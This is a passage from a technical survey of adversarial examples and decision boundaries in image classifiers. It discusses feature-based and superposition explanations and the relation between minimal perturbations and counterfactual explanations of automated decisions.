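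Measuring the size of the decision boundary directly is impractical, so Burfitt and colleagues measure the layer of points within a small distance ε of it. For small ε, the layer's volume is about 2ε times the boundary's size. For instance, a curve of length 10 with ε = 0.01 has a strip of area 0.2 around it. A formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 gives the corrections for curvature, which fade as ε shrinks. To estimate the layer's volume, Burfitt and colleagues draw 100,000 random points, apply the fast gradient sign method with step ε to each, and count how many change label. They do this in small cubes around the training images, and again around boundary points that lie between two training images of different classes.

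A fast gradient step can miss a nearby boundary, so the estimate is a lower bound. This is less of a problem here than in a robustness test because the steps are tiny, between 0.0003 and 0.003 of the pixel range. A more difficult problem is that the fast gradient method measures ε in the ℓ∞ norm, while Weyl's formula requires ℓ2. Burfitt and colleagues argue that in many dimensions the two distances differ by a nearly constant factor, so the mismatch wouldn't affect comparisons. But they assume a randomly oriented boundary in their proof, and research on universal perturbations found that the boundary's orientation near images is far from random.

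They tested whether networks with less boundary are more accurate on new images. They trained small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with varying amounts of dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, and measured ten networks at each setting. In convolutional networks, the volume around the training images was usually lowest at, or slightly below, the dropout rate that gave the best accuracy. The volume between classes generally rose with dropout, even while accuracy was improving.

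Fully connected networks didn't follow a single pattern. On Fashion-MNIST, the volume around the training images fell steadily as dropout increased, and accuracy peaked where the volume between classes was highest. On CIFAR-10, the results were noisy, with three separate peaks in accuracy. Burfitt and colleagues overstate their results for convolutional networks when they say that volume is inversely proportional to accuracy. This fits only one of their two measurements, and only approximately. They didn't measure robustness, so it remains open whether the boundary is also farther from the images when a network has less of it.

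## How training data place the boundary

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) studied how the properties of training data determine where a network's boundary lies. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, they claim that networks form boundaries only along discriminative features, which are properties that differ between the training classes. If so, a short distance to the boundary in some direction shows that the network uses a feature in that direction.

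The argument has four steps:

1. To lower the loss, training has to make the logits differ between classes, and it can do so only through features that differ between them.
2. In any other direction, the logits should hardly change.
3. The boundary should therefore be close in the directions of the features in use and far away in the rest.
4. If someone changes the features in the training data, the boundary should move to match.

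A classifier can separate its training data even if its logits vary in directions where the classes don't differ. Suppose one class sits at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0). The boundary x₁ = 0 separates them and is at distance 1 from each. The boundary x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 separates them equally well but is only about 0.1 away, and the shortest path to it runs almost entirely along x₂, where the classes don't differ. Only experiments can show whether training produces boundaries like this.

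Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore measured the boundary distance with the perturbation confined to a chosen subspace S:

Δ_S(x) = min ‖r‖ such that r is in S and k̂(x + r) ≠ k̂(x)

For a flat boundary, the distance within S is |f(x)| divided by the length of the part of w that lies in S. The tumour at (10, 10) is 7 from the boundary when both measurements can change, 35/4 = 8.75 when only the second can, and 35/3 ≈ 11.7 when only the first can. For deep networks, they used the version of DeepFool that projects the gradients onto S. They let pixel values leave the valid range because they wanted to measure distances rather than produce realistic images.

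### One useful feature among a hundred

Their first test used artificial data with a known answer. Each of 10,000 training points had 100 coordinates. One coordinate depended only on the class, and the other 99 held random noise with standard deviation 1. They rotated the data so that the useful direction didn't line up with any single input. A network with ten hidden layers of 500 units classified every test point correctly. The table gives the distances for 1,000 points, with logistic regression for comparison.

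| Directions the perturbation could use | Network, 5th percentile | Network, median | Network, 95th percentile | Logistic regression, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The useful direction | 1.74 | 2.50 | 3.22 | 2.49 |
| All 99 noise directions | 4.85 | 12.36 | 31.60 | 38.3 |
| 3 dimensions within the noise | 30.68 | 102.0 | 229.5 | 193.0 |
| 3 random dimensions of the full space | 17.21 | 27.90 | 80.61 | 12.08 |

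The network's boundary was about five times as far away in the noise directions as in the useful direction, even though the perturbation could lie anywhere in 99 dimensions. A shift of 12.36 is more than twelve standard deviations of the noise, so it moves a point far outside the training data.

The network was still somewhat sensitive to noise. For one point in twenty, its boundary lay within a distance of 4.85 in the noise directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues prove that even a linear classifier picks up some noise from a finite training set. But the boundary of logistic regression was three times as far away in those directions as the network's, so the rest of the network's sensitivity must have another source.

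The reported distance to the boundary, 2.50, is half what the paper's description of the data implies. According to the paper, the useful coordinate equals ε times the label, with ε = 5 and labels of +1 and −1. The classes would then sit at +5 and −5, and a boundary halfway between them would be 5 away from each. The paper describes the 2.50 as ε/2, but neither it nor the supplement explains why. DeepFool can't have caused the discrepancy, since it can overestimate a distance but not underestimate it. An off-centre boundary can't explain it either, because logistic regression has a single flat boundary, and 90% of the points, from two equally large classes, were between 2.39 and 2.60 from it. The classes must have been about 5 apart, so ε was probably the gap between them in the code. This discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between directions.

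### Coarse and fine detail in images

Because nobody knows in advance which features a real image dataset contains, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues defined their subspaces using the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns ranging from coarse (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). Each subspace contained waves of similar frequency. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close to the images in low-frequency subspaces and far away in high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10, the distance varied much less with frequency. Each dataset's pattern was similar across architectures and between training and test images.

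The architecture might make networks insensitive to fine detail, whatever the data. One experiment tested this by swapping the low and high frequencies of every image and training new networks on the results. The swap preserves the distance between any two images, so it moves the features to new directions without destroying information. On MNIST and ImageNet, the short distances to the boundary moved to the high frequencies, although the new pattern wasn't an exact mirror image. Accuracy barely changed on MNIST and fell from 76.2% to 68.1% on ImageNet. Some difference is unsurprising, because convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels, which normally look alike, and the swap disrupts that similarity.

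A DenseNet-121 network was trained on CIFAR-10 images from which the fine, high-frequency wave patterns had been removed, leaving a quarter of the patterns. Its decision boundary was far from the images in the high-frequency directions. It classified 89.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 93.0% for a network trained on ordinary images. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 27.5% on the filtered images. This drop shows that the ordinary network depended on fine detail, and the result doesn't rely on any measurement of distance.

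Networks can also lose and regain such boundaries. One network trained on a mixture of coarse-only and fine-only images classified 57.3% of the fine-only images correctly. After 30 more epochs on coarse-only images, its accuracy on fine-only images fell to 10.0%, which is chance level, and the boundary moved farther from the images in the high frequencies. Another 30 epochs on the mixture raised that accuracy to 59.1%.

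It is less clear why the boundary recedes. In the artificial data, noise filled the useless directions, so training penalised relying on them, but the filtered images contain nothing in the high frequencies. In a linear classifier, each training step changes the weights by some combination of the training images, so training on filtered images would leave the high-frequency weights as they were. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every step, would shrink them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used it for their CIFAR-10 networks. If the 30-epoch run on coarse images used their usual settings, weight decay would have cut a linear classifier's high-frequency weights to about a quarter. A convolutional network has no separate weights for each frequency, so this is only a rough estimate, but weight decay may have caused part of the effect that they attribute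 to training in general.

Training data can contain useful features in directions where a network's boundary is distant. Networks trained on ordinary MNIST have a distant boundary in the high frequencies, which carry the digits' fine detail. Yet a network trained on MNIST with the low frequencies removed classified 98.7% of the filtered digits correctly, so the high frequencies contain nearly enough information to do the whole task.

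### Small shifts in the training points

Tiny differences between training sets can change where the boundary forms. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues made another artificial dataset in which either of two directions, u₁ or u₂, was enough to classify every point. Along u₁, the classes lay on opposite sides of zero, separated by a small gap that depended on ε. Along u₂, they alternated every 10 units.

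When ε was below 0.2, the network separated the stripes and nearly ignored u₁. Above 0.5, it abruptly switched to a single boundary across u₁ and ignored the stripes. Shifting every training point by a fraction of a unit along u₁ had removed the boundaries along u₂. The switch also made the network less robust, because a boundary between stripes can be 5 units from the points, while the new one was much closer. A network may therefore use only one of two features that each separate the classes perfectly, and that feature may be the less robust one. The researchers conjecture that training tends to put all the points of a class in one connected region, joined by straight paths if possible.

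They think adversarial training works in a similar way. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations it added to the training images were mostly low-frequency, but the boundary moved away most in the high frequencies. Fine-tuning a network with just 100 images moved by DeepFool also pushed the boundary well away from those images, with much less effect on others.

### Useful features that people can't see

If a network's boundary follows useful features, an adversarial perturbation should contain some of them, even if it looks like noise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive when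 an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for each input, and non-robust otherwise.

Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and an input consists of two measurements. The first is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time, so its product with the label averages 0.8. The second is always 0.1 times the label, so the same average is 1 once the measurement is multiplied by 10. An attacker who can change each original measurement by 0.2 can lower the first average to 0.6 and the second to −1, which makes the second measurement indicate the wrong class every time. A classifier trained in the ordinary way will still rely heavily on the second measurement, because it is the more accurate of the two without an attack.

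Ilyas and colleagues looked for such features in real images with the following procedure:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as cat.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label it "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Do the same for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

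Although the labels in this training set look wrong to a person, a network trained on it with random target classes classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance. In another version, every class had a fixed target, so all dogs might be labelled as cats. A network that learned the visible shapes from this version would label ordinary dogs as cats and get almost everything wrong, but the actual network still classified 43.7% correctly. This lower figure is stronger evidence that the network learned from the perturbations, because they outweighed visible features that pointed to the wrong answer. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

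The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the target class. Researchers disagree about what these patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of features that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in general, because if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

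### Perturbations without a feature

Some adversarial examples contain no such pattern. Preetum Nakkiran made perturbations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. When Crawford and colleagues trained a network on relabelled images of this kind, its accuracy on ordinary images was roughly chance, at 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that non-robust features are enough to make networks vulnerable.

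Crawford and colleagues call these examples adversarial bugs, or blind spots of one trained network. To measure how common bugs are, they trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting points. If a perturbation changes the original network's predicted label but hardly affects the average output of the copies, it is probably a bug. By one of their thresholds, bugs made up 51.4% of successful attacks at an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255, 32.3% at 3/255, and 0.1% at 8/255.

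DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation, and bugs are most common among small ones. Crawford and colleagues estimate that changing the features of an image takes an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.38 on an ordinary ResNet-50. Paiton and colleagues found a boundary within 0.25 of 98 out of 100 images on a network of the same design. The comparison is uncertain because the networks came from different training runs, and the 0.38 estimate may be too high because the search followed the gradients of the copies. Still, the nearest boundary point may often be a bug, in which case a short distance reflects a quirk of one network and not a feature of the training data.

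Training also affects the two weaknesses differently. Sharpness-aware minimisation favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 51.4% to 9.2%, but changing the features still took a perturbation of 0.38. Adversarial training raised that perturbation to 1.61 and also gave some protection against bugs.

### Rival explanations of adversarial examples

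Several other explanations don't require the perturbation to contain a useful feature. The oldest is the linearity account of Goodfellow and colleagues. It explains why many tiny changes can add up to a large effect, but not why a network is sensitive to some directions and not others.

Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin proposed in 2016 that boundaries tilt towards the data, as in the example of x₁ + 10x₂ = 0. Their proposal conflicts most directly with the claim of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, because a tilted boundary is close to the data in a direction that doesn't distinguish the training classes. With the filtered images, the boundary receded in the empty directions, which is evidence against strong tilting, but weight decay may have removed the tilt.

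A boundary can be close to an input without any training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a convolutional network with random weights usually has an adversarial example at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d from an input x, where d is the number of input values. Their proof covers two-class networks with smooth units, a fixed number of layers and limits on their width. 1/√d is 1.8% for CIFAR-10 and 0.26% for ImageNet, similar to the relative sizes of DeepFool's average perturbations in the 2016 experiments. The theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, so the match may be partly luck, but a distance of this size alone doesn't show that a network has learned a feature. Comparing directions, or networks before and after a change to the data, gives better evidence. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did both, though they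 report no baseline distances for untrained networks.

Superposition is a newer explanation. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, three features can share a plane with directions 120 degrees apart, but increasing one by 1 then lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. This interference stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can nudge many features together so that their interference adds up.

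Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. On ResNet-18, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and only indirectly. They also suggest an alternative explanation of the relabelling experiment, that the perturbations encode interfering combinations of patterns the network really uses.

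Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that correlations in the training data determine which perturbations fool their small networks, because features that often occur together settle into directions that limit interference. When the correlations were strong enough to make separately trained networks arrange their features the same way, 98% of attacks on one network also worked on another, compared with 5% for uncorrelated data. In networks with as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

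The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues forced a CIFAR-10 network to pass its information through a narrow layer, then used the overlap between classes to predict how an attack would affect the logits of classes not involved in it. The predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

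Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute adversarial examples to the size of the region a network assigns to each class. They collected inputs that a CIFAR-10 network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and found that these spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of a class spread over about 10 by the same measure. If a region fills nearly the whole space, every image is close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust. But the search for these inputs started from random noise, which already spreads over every dimension, so the 3,060 figure may be too high. The correlation also doesn't establish which property causes the other.

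The dispute was still open in 2026. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) varied the resolution of images and found strong evidence that more dimensions make networks more vulnerable, but did not settle whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the networks themselves. Stevinson and colleagues think several causes contribute, and this view fits the evidence best. The relabelling experiment is hard to explain unless many perturbations contain useful patterns, but bugs and random networks show that boundaries can be close for other reasons.

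### The choice of directions

The method of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues works only if the chosen subspaces roughly match the features. When they replaced the wave patterns with random directions, the differences disappeared, because every random subspace contains a little of each feature. The same problem appeared in the artificial data, where the boundary was 102.0 away in three noise dimensions but 27.90 away in three random dimensions of the full space, because the random dimensions included a small part of the useful direction.

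An even pattern of distances could therefore mean that CIFAR-10 networks use features at every frequency, or that the waves match the networks' features badly. The drop to 27.5% accuracy on filtered images supports the first explanation for DenseNet-121. But the effect varied with architecture, and VGG-19 still classified 61.4% of the filtered images correctly.

### Whether DeepFool's error could reverse the comparisons

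DeepFool overestimates the distance to the decision boundary, by a factor of about three or four on some networks. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues chose DeepFool partly on the grounds that slower attacks generally produced very similar perturbations, but a later comparison by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues contradicts that claim.

DeepFool can only overestimate distances, so it would reverse a comparison only if it overestimated the longer distance by a factor greater than the ratio between the two measured distances. In the artificial data, that ratio is 12.36/2.50, or 4.9. The distance in the useful direction is fairly reliable because DeepFool searched along a single line and couldn't choose a wrong angle. If the distance in the noise directions were 4.2 times too large, the worst typical overestimate in that later comparison, the true median would be about 2.9, which is still larger than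 2.50 but removes most of the difference.

In the image experiments, if DeepFool overestimated the distance equally at every frequency, the error would cancel out when frequencies are compared. The overestimate more likely grows with distance, because DeepFool's linear approximation gets worse farther from the image. That would exaggerate the difference between frequencies but not create it. The swap also rules out an error caused by the fine waves themselves, since the long distances moved to the coarse waves when the features moved.

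Comparisons between networks are less reliable, because DeepFool overestimates the distance to the boundary more for some networks than for others. On ImageNet, its median perturbation was about 3.4 times the size of the best available for an ordinary ResNet-50 but only 1.7 times for an adversarially trained one, so DeepFool understated the benefit of adversarial training. Those figures are for unrestricted perturbations, and the overestimate could also differ by frequency. The finding that adversarial training moves the boundary most in the high frequencies therefore needs checking with a stronger attack confined to the same subspaces.

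## Whether a minimal perturbation explains a decision

Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application from someone who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank tells the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining automated decisions to people with statements like this. A counterfactual explanation describes a close alternative input that would have received a different decision. Finding one is almost the same as finding a minimal perturbation, and Wachter and colleagues accepted that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name". Yet the loan statement seems to explain something, while an adversarial example seems to show only that the classifier is easy to fool. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call this difference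 the explanatory divide.

### Loans and handwritten digits

Wachter and colleagues were responding to a debate about whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation. They wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. They took the idea of closeness from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that "if S had been the case, Q would have been the case" is true if Q holds in the possible world most like ours in which S holds. Counterfactual explanations replace possible worlds with inputs and use a distance to measure how alike they are. Lewis admitted that the vague notion of similarity was his theory's weakness, and the choice of distance causes a comparable problem for counterfactual explanations.

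*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) includes a loan example in which one search can produce both a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial example. A bank's model would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer outstanding loan. It would also have approved the loan if she had declared two more pets than she owns. The first change gives her something to work towards, and the second exploits a feature that the bank probably won't check.

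In the other case, a postal service uses a network to read handwritten digits and pays the sender €5 for every misdirected item. Its engineers look for changes that turn a 6 into a 5 and learn that the network relies on the line at the lower left. A fraudster also looks for changes and finds that a few dots around a 0 make the network read it as a 5.

Even the loan statement is only about the model. If the applicant needs five years to raise her salary, the model may by then reject her for her age, or the bank may have replaced the model. The fraudster has a similar problem, because poor printing or a different camera angle can make the perturbation fail.

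### The link to DeepFool

Wachter and colleagues look for a small change δ that brings the score f close to a target s. If squared Euclidean length measures the size of the change, the search minimises

(f(x + δ) − s)² + λ‖δ‖²

where λ sets how much length counts. For a linear score, f(x) = w·x + b, the derivative is zero when

(w·δ − (s − f(x)))w + λδ = 0

The first term is a multiple of w, so δ must be one too. Writing δ = cw gives c(‖w‖² + λ) = s − f(x), and therefore

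δ = (s − f(x))w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

The score is 0 on the boundary. With s = 0, the solution approaches DeepFool's step, −f(x)w/‖w‖², as λ goes to 0.

For any positive λ, the change stops short of the boundary and leaves a score gap of λf(x)/(λ + ‖w‖²). The tumour at (10, 10) has a score gap of 35, and ‖w‖² is 25. With λ = 25 the change takes it only halfway to the boundary, and with λ = 1 it leaves a gap of 1.35. The label is still malignant in both cases, so neither result is a counterfactual. This can be fixed by aiming past the boundary. With λ = 1, a target of s = −1.4 gives exactly DeepFool's perturbation of (−4.2, −5.6).

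Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, claimed that the two methods agree exactly at s = 0 and λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1). Direct calculation shows that they don't. For the tumour, this λ is 25/24, and the change leaves a gap of 1.4. The mistake is in their appendix, which drops a factor of 1/λ when inverting a matrix. The resulting formula makes the change longer as the penalty on length increases, which can't be right. It also makes the recommended λ negative whenever ‖w‖ is less than 1, so the search would favour longer changes. They noticed the negative values but kept the formula.

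Pawelczyk and colleagues (2022) restored the factor in the published version and claimed equality only in the limit as λ goes to 0. They still describe the search as increasing λ until the score reaches its target, but λ multiplies the length in their formula, so it has to decrease. Increasing λ is correct in the formula of Wachter and colleagues, where it multiplies the score term.

The result is exact only for linear scores. On a deep network, DeepFool repeatedly linearizes the network and steps to the boundary of that approximation, while the counterfactual search usually follows the gradient of the whole objective in small steps. The two methods can therefore end at different points on the boundary, even when λ is tiny.

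The choice of distance matters more than λ. Wachter and colleagues preferred a distance that divides each feature's absolute change by that feature's typical spread, then adds up the results. For a linear score, the smallest change under this distance alters only the feature whose weight multiplied by its spread is largest. If both tumour measurements have the same spread, the explanation given to the doctor is that the second should have been 8.75 lower. If the first measurement's spread is twice as large, the explanation for the same classifier is that the first should have been 11.7 lower.

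### How similar the results are

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared explanation methods with attacks on three datasets: Adult (predicting whether a person earns over $50,000), COMPAS (whether to release a defendant on bail) and German Credit (whether an applicant qualifies for credit). They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset. To compare two methods, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then computed the correlation between the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

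The two explanation methods were Wachter's and C-CHVAE, which looks for a counterfactual that resembles the training data. The attacks included DeepFool and the Natural Adversarial Example method (NAE), which also looks for realistic inputs. The table gives average correlations, first for logistic regression and then for the neural network.

| Methods compared | COMPAS | Adult | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
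| Wachter and DeepFool | 0.91, 0.97 | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.92, 0.97 |
| Wachter and NAE | 0.57, 0.71 | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.44, 0.71 |
| C-CHVAE and DeepFool | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.80, 0.63 | 0.57, 0.72 |
| C-CHVAE and NAE | 0.94, 1.00 | 0.90, 0.98 | 0.99, 0.99 |

Wachter's method and DeepFool agree closely, but not as closely as the theory predicts. In logistic regression, both methods' changes should be multiples of the weight vector w, so the correlation between them should be 1. Adam, the optimiser used for Wachter's method, is a likely cause of the difference, because it scales each feature's steps separately and may stop at a different point on the boundary.

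The experiment also made the methods more alike than they are in normal use. Pawelczyk and colleagues used Euclidean distance throughout, instead of Wachter's spread-adjusted distance, and allowed every feature to change, including age and race. Rank correlations also ignore the size of the changes. The results are good evidence that the two searches coincide when they use the same distance, but they provide little evidence about the explanations a bank would produce with a sparse distance and a list of fixed features.

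### The true label and strict closeness

Freiesleben distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples by the true label. A counterfactual only needs a different label from the original, while an adversarial example must also be misclassified, meaning that a competent person would judge its new label wrong. With a perfect digit classifier, a search starting from a 3 might find a similar-looking 9, which is a counterfactual, but there would be no adversarial examples because the classifier never makes a mistake.

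This argument successfully distinguishes attacks from other changes, but it doesn't show which changes are explanations. The nearest input that an ordinary network labels differently from a picture of a dog may still look like a dog. It would then be both an adversarial example and a counterfactual. Freiesleben accepts this overlap and considers misclassified counterfactuals desirable for finding bugs or contesting a decision.

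The test also needs a true label, which may be unknown or may not exist. If the applicant with the invented pets would have repaid the loan, approving her is the correct decision, so her lie isn't an adversarial example by this definition, even though she tricked the bank. Browne and Swift go further and argue that when a model decides who gets a loan, there is no independent truth to compare its decision with. Freiesleben suggests replacing the true label with a causal model, so that a change is adversarial if it affects the prediction through a causally irrelevant feature, such as pets. But causal models are hard to obtain and may make no sense for individual pixels.

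Freiesleben's other condition is that a counterfactual must be as close to the input as possible, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker. Suppose a higher salary would secure the loan and the model ignores gender. An applicant with a higher salary and a different gender would also get the loan, but using this as the counterfactual would wrongly suggest that gender mattered. The smallest perturbation in the ℓ2 norm that changes the label can't include an unnecessary change like this, because undoing it would give a smaller perturbation that still changes the label.

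DeepFool doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation. Its perturbations are about three times longer than necessary on some networks, so they may include changes that the decision didn't depend on. Freiesleben makes the same objection to another gradient-based explanation method that doesn't guarantee the closest result. But requiring exactly the nearest input with a different label is too strict, because such an input often doesn't exist. Scores tie on the boundary, and any point beyond it can usually be moved slightly closer to the original input. Some tolerance is therefore unavoidable, but a line search can make it small.

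Closeness doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. Two counterfactuals can be equally close to the input but change it in different ways. Some researchers present several and others choose the most relevant one, but Freiesleben considers the problem unsolved.

### Changes that people can describe

Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why adversarial examples don't explain a model's decisions. The attacks use unsuitable distance measures, which spread the change over many features, and they produce images that don't correspond to possible worlds.

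Browne and Swift argue that neither sparsity nor possible worlds can separate explanations from adversarial examples. Other researchers had shown that changing a single pixel is enough to make a network misclassify most images, and even this sparsest possible change explains nothing to a person. Adversarial images can also exist in the real world, since they can still fool a network after someone prints them and photographs them with a cheap camera. Freiesleben adds that a better distance measure might not help. Many adversarial images look identical to the originals, so any measure that matches human judgement should also treat them as close.

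Browne and Swift think the difference is in what the features mean. Income and body-mass index mean something to the person receiving the explanation, unlike the redness of one pixel. An explanation doesn't have to justify the decision. If changing an applicant's race would have reversed a hiring decision, that fact explains the decision and is also a reason to overturn it.

Freiesleben objects that a change to meaningful features can still be an attack. Researchers have built adversarial examples for tabular data by altering features that experts consider irrelevant. The invented pets are an attack of this kind, and anyone can understand them. However, the objection shows only that meaningful features don't distinguish explanations from attacks. A bank's engineer who learns that two extra pets reverse a decision has still learned something important about the model, and can say what it is.

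For images, Browne and Swift suggest describing the change by what happens inside the network. If a hidden unit responds to hubcaps, the explanation could be that the network would have labelled the image "car" instead of "building" if that unit had been more active. This requires units with a clear meaning, which were the exception in the research they cite. One unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, which is the kind of unit superposition would produce.

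### Keeping to realistic inputs

A third answer is that a change explains a decision only if the altered input could plausibly occur. Methods can enforce this by penalising distance from the nearest training case, requiring a path through well-populated parts of the data, or respecting known causal relations between features. Others search with a generative model, which learns to produce inputs like those in the training data. C-CHVAE, for example, compresses an applicant's record into a short code, tries codes increasingly far from the original, and converts each back into a record until one receives a different label.

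Restricting the perturbation to realistic inputs can increase the distance to the boundary but never reduce it, and may also change the explanation. Suppose the two tumour measurements are always equal in real patients. The nearest realistic boundary point is then (5, 5), at a distance of 7.07 instead of 7. The explanation becomes that both measurements would have to be 5 lower, whereas the unrestricted perturbation lowers the second by more than the first. In experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues, C-CHVAE's correlation with DeepFool was between 0.57 and 0.80, well below that of Wachter's method.

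But realism doesn't separate explanations from attacks. NAE, an attack, searches the codes of a generative model just as C-CHVAE does. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the two have the same objective if they use the same generative model and every feature may change. Their correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 partly reflect this, because the experiments used the same model for both. Freiesleben points out that realistic inputs of a kind missing from the training data make the most dangerous adversarial examples.

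*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) describes a method that builds an attack on an image classifier through a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. The diffusion model is meant to suppress fine patterns and other unnatural changes, leaving a change that people can see, even if the classifier has had no adversarial training. Removing only fine patterns would not be enough, because coarse ones can also fool a network.

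All these methods can also hide what the classifier does. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, note that one can generate plausible counterfactuals even for a model that is highly vulnerable to implausible ones. The applicant sees a sensible explanation, although a much smaller and stranger change would also have reversed the decision. The explanation also depends on the generative model, so a poor generator can produce a poor explanation of a good classifier.

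### Three hard cases

A handwritten 1 can gain a bar at the top until both the network and a person read it as a 7. This change correctly does not count as an attack under Freiesleben's test, and the image is realistic. The example is harder to reconcile with Browne and Swift's position, because people can describe the change even though the individual pixels mean nothing. Meaning has to apply to the change as a whole rather than to each input value. The bar is unlikely to be the minimal perturbation on an ordinary network, because such a network usually has a decision boundary much closer to the image.

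Suppose a network labels a photograph of a dog as "cat", and an invisible perturbation changes the label to "dog". The new label is correct, so this isn't an adversarial example, even though the perturbation resembles an adversarial one. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* uses such perturbations to correct labels. A person comparing the two photographs still could not tell why the network made the mistake. Whether the altered photograph counts as realistic depends on the measure. By pixel distance it is about as close to real photographs as the original, but a model of fine image detail might classify it as unrealistic.

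In the last case, an invisible perturbation makes the network label a dog as "cat" by adding a pattern that occurs in photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks use such non-robust features. The change misleads by Freiesleben's standard, nobody can put it into words, and a dog with a cat's fine texture is not a realistic animal. Yet it reveals a feature the network relies on. Rejecting it as an explanation would discard true information about the network because people can't see the pattern.

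A minimal perturbation that someone has checked always shows something true about the classifier near one input. It is a useful explanation only to a person who can describe the change. The true label matters for deciding whether the change exposes a mistake, and anyone who intends to act on the change should also consider whether it is realistic.

### Perturbations of adversarially trained networks

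Another approach is to change the network so that its smallest perturbations are easier to understand. In the two-measurement example of a non-robust feature, a classifier that uses only the second measurement, which equals 0.1 times the label, is always right, but a change of just over 0.1 reverses its decision. Training against changes of up to 0.2 makes the classifier rely on the first measurement, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Reversing its decision then takes a change of just over 1 in the first measurement, which is much easier to notice.

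Altmeyer and colleagues cite two studies that found evidence of this effect in real networks. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) found that counterfactuals tend to be more meaningful when the network is more robust. Schut and others (2021) found it almost trivial to generate interpretable counterfactuals for groups of adversarially trained networks.

The smallest perturbation is not always visible. Paiton and colleagues found that, for an adversarially trained network, perturbations became noticeable only around the 20th direction, so the nearest boundary point usually still looked like the original image. Counterfactual methods can continue past the boundary until the network assigns the new class a high probability, which may be why their images look more meaningful than minimally perturbed ones.

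A legible perturbation also depends on the network used to compute it. If a hospital uses an ordinary network and explains its decisions with an adversarially trained copy, the explanation may include features that the original hardly used. Replacing the original with the copy avoids this problem but usually lowers accuracy. In the two-measurement example, accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

### Counterfactual training

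Altmeyer and colleagues use counterfactuals during training, to make the network itself respond to more sensible changes. Their procedure adds the following steps to ordinary training:

1. Select some training inputs at random, and give each a random target class that differs from its current prediction.
2. Follow the gradient from each input towards the target class.
3. Save the most altered point along the way at which no feature has changed by more than ε, and use it for adversarial training.
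4. If the search reaches the target class with enough confidence, compare the finished counterfactual with a real example of that class. Raise the network's target logit for the real example and lower it for the counterfactual.

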